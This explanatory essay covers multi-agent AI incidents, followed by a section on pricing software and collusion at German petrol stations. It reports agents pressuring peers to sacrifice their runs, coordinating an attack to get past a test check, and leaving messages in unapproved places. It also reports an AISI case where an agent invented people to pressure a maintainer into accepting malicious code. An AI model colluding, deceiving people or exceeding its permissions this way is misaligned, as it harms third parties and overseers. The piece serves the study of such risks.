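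Some agents ran experiments that would probably ruin their own chance of success, so that the others could learn from the result. The agents that recruited these volunteers sometimes pressured them heavily. One volunteer could go ahead only if it accepted "permadeath", and it did. Another still had a very large budget for further work and asked whether it should give that up. After some urging it agreed, reasoning that "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

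Many volunteers believed that the scorer would fail them anyway, so they sacrificed less than it might seem. Suppose an agent thinks it has a 2% chance of passing, and that its experiment would raise the chances of 300 others by one percentage point each. By volunteering, it gives up 0.02 expected successes and the others gain 3. It should volunteer if it values another agent's success at even 1% of its own. If it had a 50% chance of passing, it would have to value another's success at about 17% of its own.

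An agent that cared only about its own score would refuse in both cases. These agents expected the experiment to end their run, so the prospect of future rewards, punishments or other dealings can't explain why they agreed.

Other agents were less willing. The agent that first proposed one kind of experiment set it up on itself, decided that what the others would learn did not justify the risk to its own task, and deleted it minutes before finishing. A different agent promised to run an experiment, then tried to put it off for two hours. It apparently gave in after another agent reminded it of its promise, but METR could not confirm that it ran the experiment.

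Training probably explains some of this. OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official collaboration tool. It believes the habit carried over to settings where the tool was switched off, and that training then reinforced it. Anderson writes in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that OpenAI also believes training agents to work under an orchestrating agent helped teach them to defer to others. OpenAI's own report mentions only collaboration, so the claim about deference is less certain.

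i24NEWS's *AI agents are learning to work together* (2026) reports three explanations that Or Rubin, a sociologist at Tel Aviv University, has suggested for the sacrifices. The agents may have given in to pressure because their training made them agreeable. They may have picked up the idea of self-sacrifice from human writing. Or their training may have rewarded groups for shared results. The first explanation implies that an agent would also give in to an outsider who pressed it hard enough, perhaps even one trying to break up the group. The third suggests that an agent would favour those it believed were its teammates. An experiment in which outsiders and teammates made the same request could help to tell these two explanations apart.

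### Help for later runs

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had a smaller incident in the same month. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity test with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent invented several people and used them to pressure the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

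One agent also left public messages offering to collaborate with others attempting the same challenge. It added instructions for reusing accounts and files it had left behind, and later agents found and used them. Similarly, at OpenAI, the agent that had brought the group together gave its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget.

AISI cautions that it saw a small number of events under unusual conditions, and that it does not yet know to what extent the agent believed the people it was deceiving were part of a fictional test.

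### One disposition repeated many times

The agents in the attack on Hugging Face had very little to disagree about, even though each had its own task and so a different goal. About 95% of them were copies of one unreleased research model, and nearly all the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol, from the same developer. Most were also stuck in the same way. Of the tasks they discussed with each other, 93% were among the 22% of tasks in OpenAI's test that no model had ever solved.

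Much of the agents' joint work was an attempt to get past a check that, as METR understands it, OpenAI was not running. The agents had all read the same paper about the test and drawn the same wrong conclusion from it. A more varied group might have included an agent that doubted that conclusion.

Sameness can also hold a very large group together. If 1,200 people were plotting something and each independently had a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that nobody would report it is about one in 170,000. Copies of a model don't decide independently, so if one of 1,200 copies sees no reason to report the others, most of the rest probably won't either. Hume's claim that a thousand neighbours could never agree to drain a meadow was about a thousand different people. The comparison with plotters is a little unfair to the agents, because some wanted to alert somebody and saw no way to do it.

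Unlike the coalitions in Acemoglu and colleagues' model, a group of this kind does not depend on its members' fear of one another. It could therefore be easy to prevent, because one change to the model or its instructions affects every copy. OpenAI found that running the agents with the instructions and software from its public products could reduce their tendency to break into systems during this test more than a hundredfold. That result concerns how agents behave from the start, so it does not show that new instructions would break up a group that had already formed.

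Being alike is not enough to make agents cooperate. Copies of a model defected together in one of Anthropic's tests, and in another, three copies with incompatible instructions sabotaged each other's work. Anthropic designed the second test after seeing similar behaviour in real use, though it does not say how often this happened. The agents at OpenAI and AISI were alike and had compatible tasks, so they avoided most of the problems that make coordination hard for generals or rival states.

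It is also unclear how much the group influenced its members. Anderson points out that an agent was unlikely to find the others unless it was already looking for a way to cheat. The 90% who joined the attack are therefore a poor guide to how a typical agent would respond to an invitation. Still, some agents gave their peers' behaviour as a reason to continue, so the group probably had some influence.

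### How often this happens

OpenAI calls the attack an "outlier scenario" that needed impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from peers. If "tens of thousands" of agents means at least 20,000, at most about 6% joined the group. But OpenAI's agents had been leaving each other messages in unapproved places since May. According to *How good are slop-vestigators*, in September outside researchers reported another message board that OpenAI agents had used.

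These reports show that agents can find one another and act together without anyone asking them to. We can't tell from them how often this happens, because nobody knows how many similar cases went unnoticed. The AISI incident was discovered through unusual data transfers, and agents that quietly shared a few answers might never be detected. Economists have the same problem with cartels, but they have hundreds of cases to study.

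The details of the OpenAI case are also less certain than its outline. The transcripts were too long for people to read, so METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, to read them. METR warns that this may have made the agents look more impressive and better coordinated than they were. METR also could not rule out that the model had deliberately misled it, though it saw no specific sign of this.

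None of these agents had a lasting conflict of interest with the others, because they ran for a few days at most and their owners were not rivals. Their behaviour is therefore weak evidence about agents that manage money for competing firms, where one firm's gain is often the other's loss.

### Pricing software at German petrol stations

Much simpler software provides some evidence about real rivals. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) studied German petrol stations, where automatic pricing programs became widely available in 2017. Neighbouring stations can win customers from each other by charging less.

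No public record shows which stations adopted the software, so the researchers looked for stations whose pricing changed abruptly in ways typical of it. Most of these changes came around the time the software became widely available. Stations might have adopted it because they already expected their local market to change. To account for this, the researchers used the decisions of each brand's headquarters, which should depend less on conditions at any one station.

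In the 2020 version of the paper by Assad and colleagues, adopting the software raised margins by 9% on average, but only at stations with local competitors. In markets with exactly two stations, margins did not change if one adopted it and rose by 28% if both did, which is a little over 2 cents on a margin of 8 cents a litre. This pattern fits weaker competition better than it fits software that was better at judging what drivers would pay, because such software should also have raised margins at stations with no competitor.

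Margins began to increase only about a year after both stations had adopted the software. The programs may have needed that long to learn that when one station cuts its price, the other soon does too, but owners may also have taken some time to trust the software and let it run.

Shared software may play a part here too. Clark and Ershov (2023), who both worked on the study, discuss how a company that sells pricing software to several competitors can become a hub through which they collude. If both stations bought from one supplier, the higher margins could come from a single program setting prices for both. If they used different suppliers, two separate programs may have learned to stop undercutting each other.

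In either case, station owners still had opposed interests, and that did not protect drivers. But undercutting is unusually easy to spot and answer in this market, because petrol stations display their prices and can match a cut within hours.
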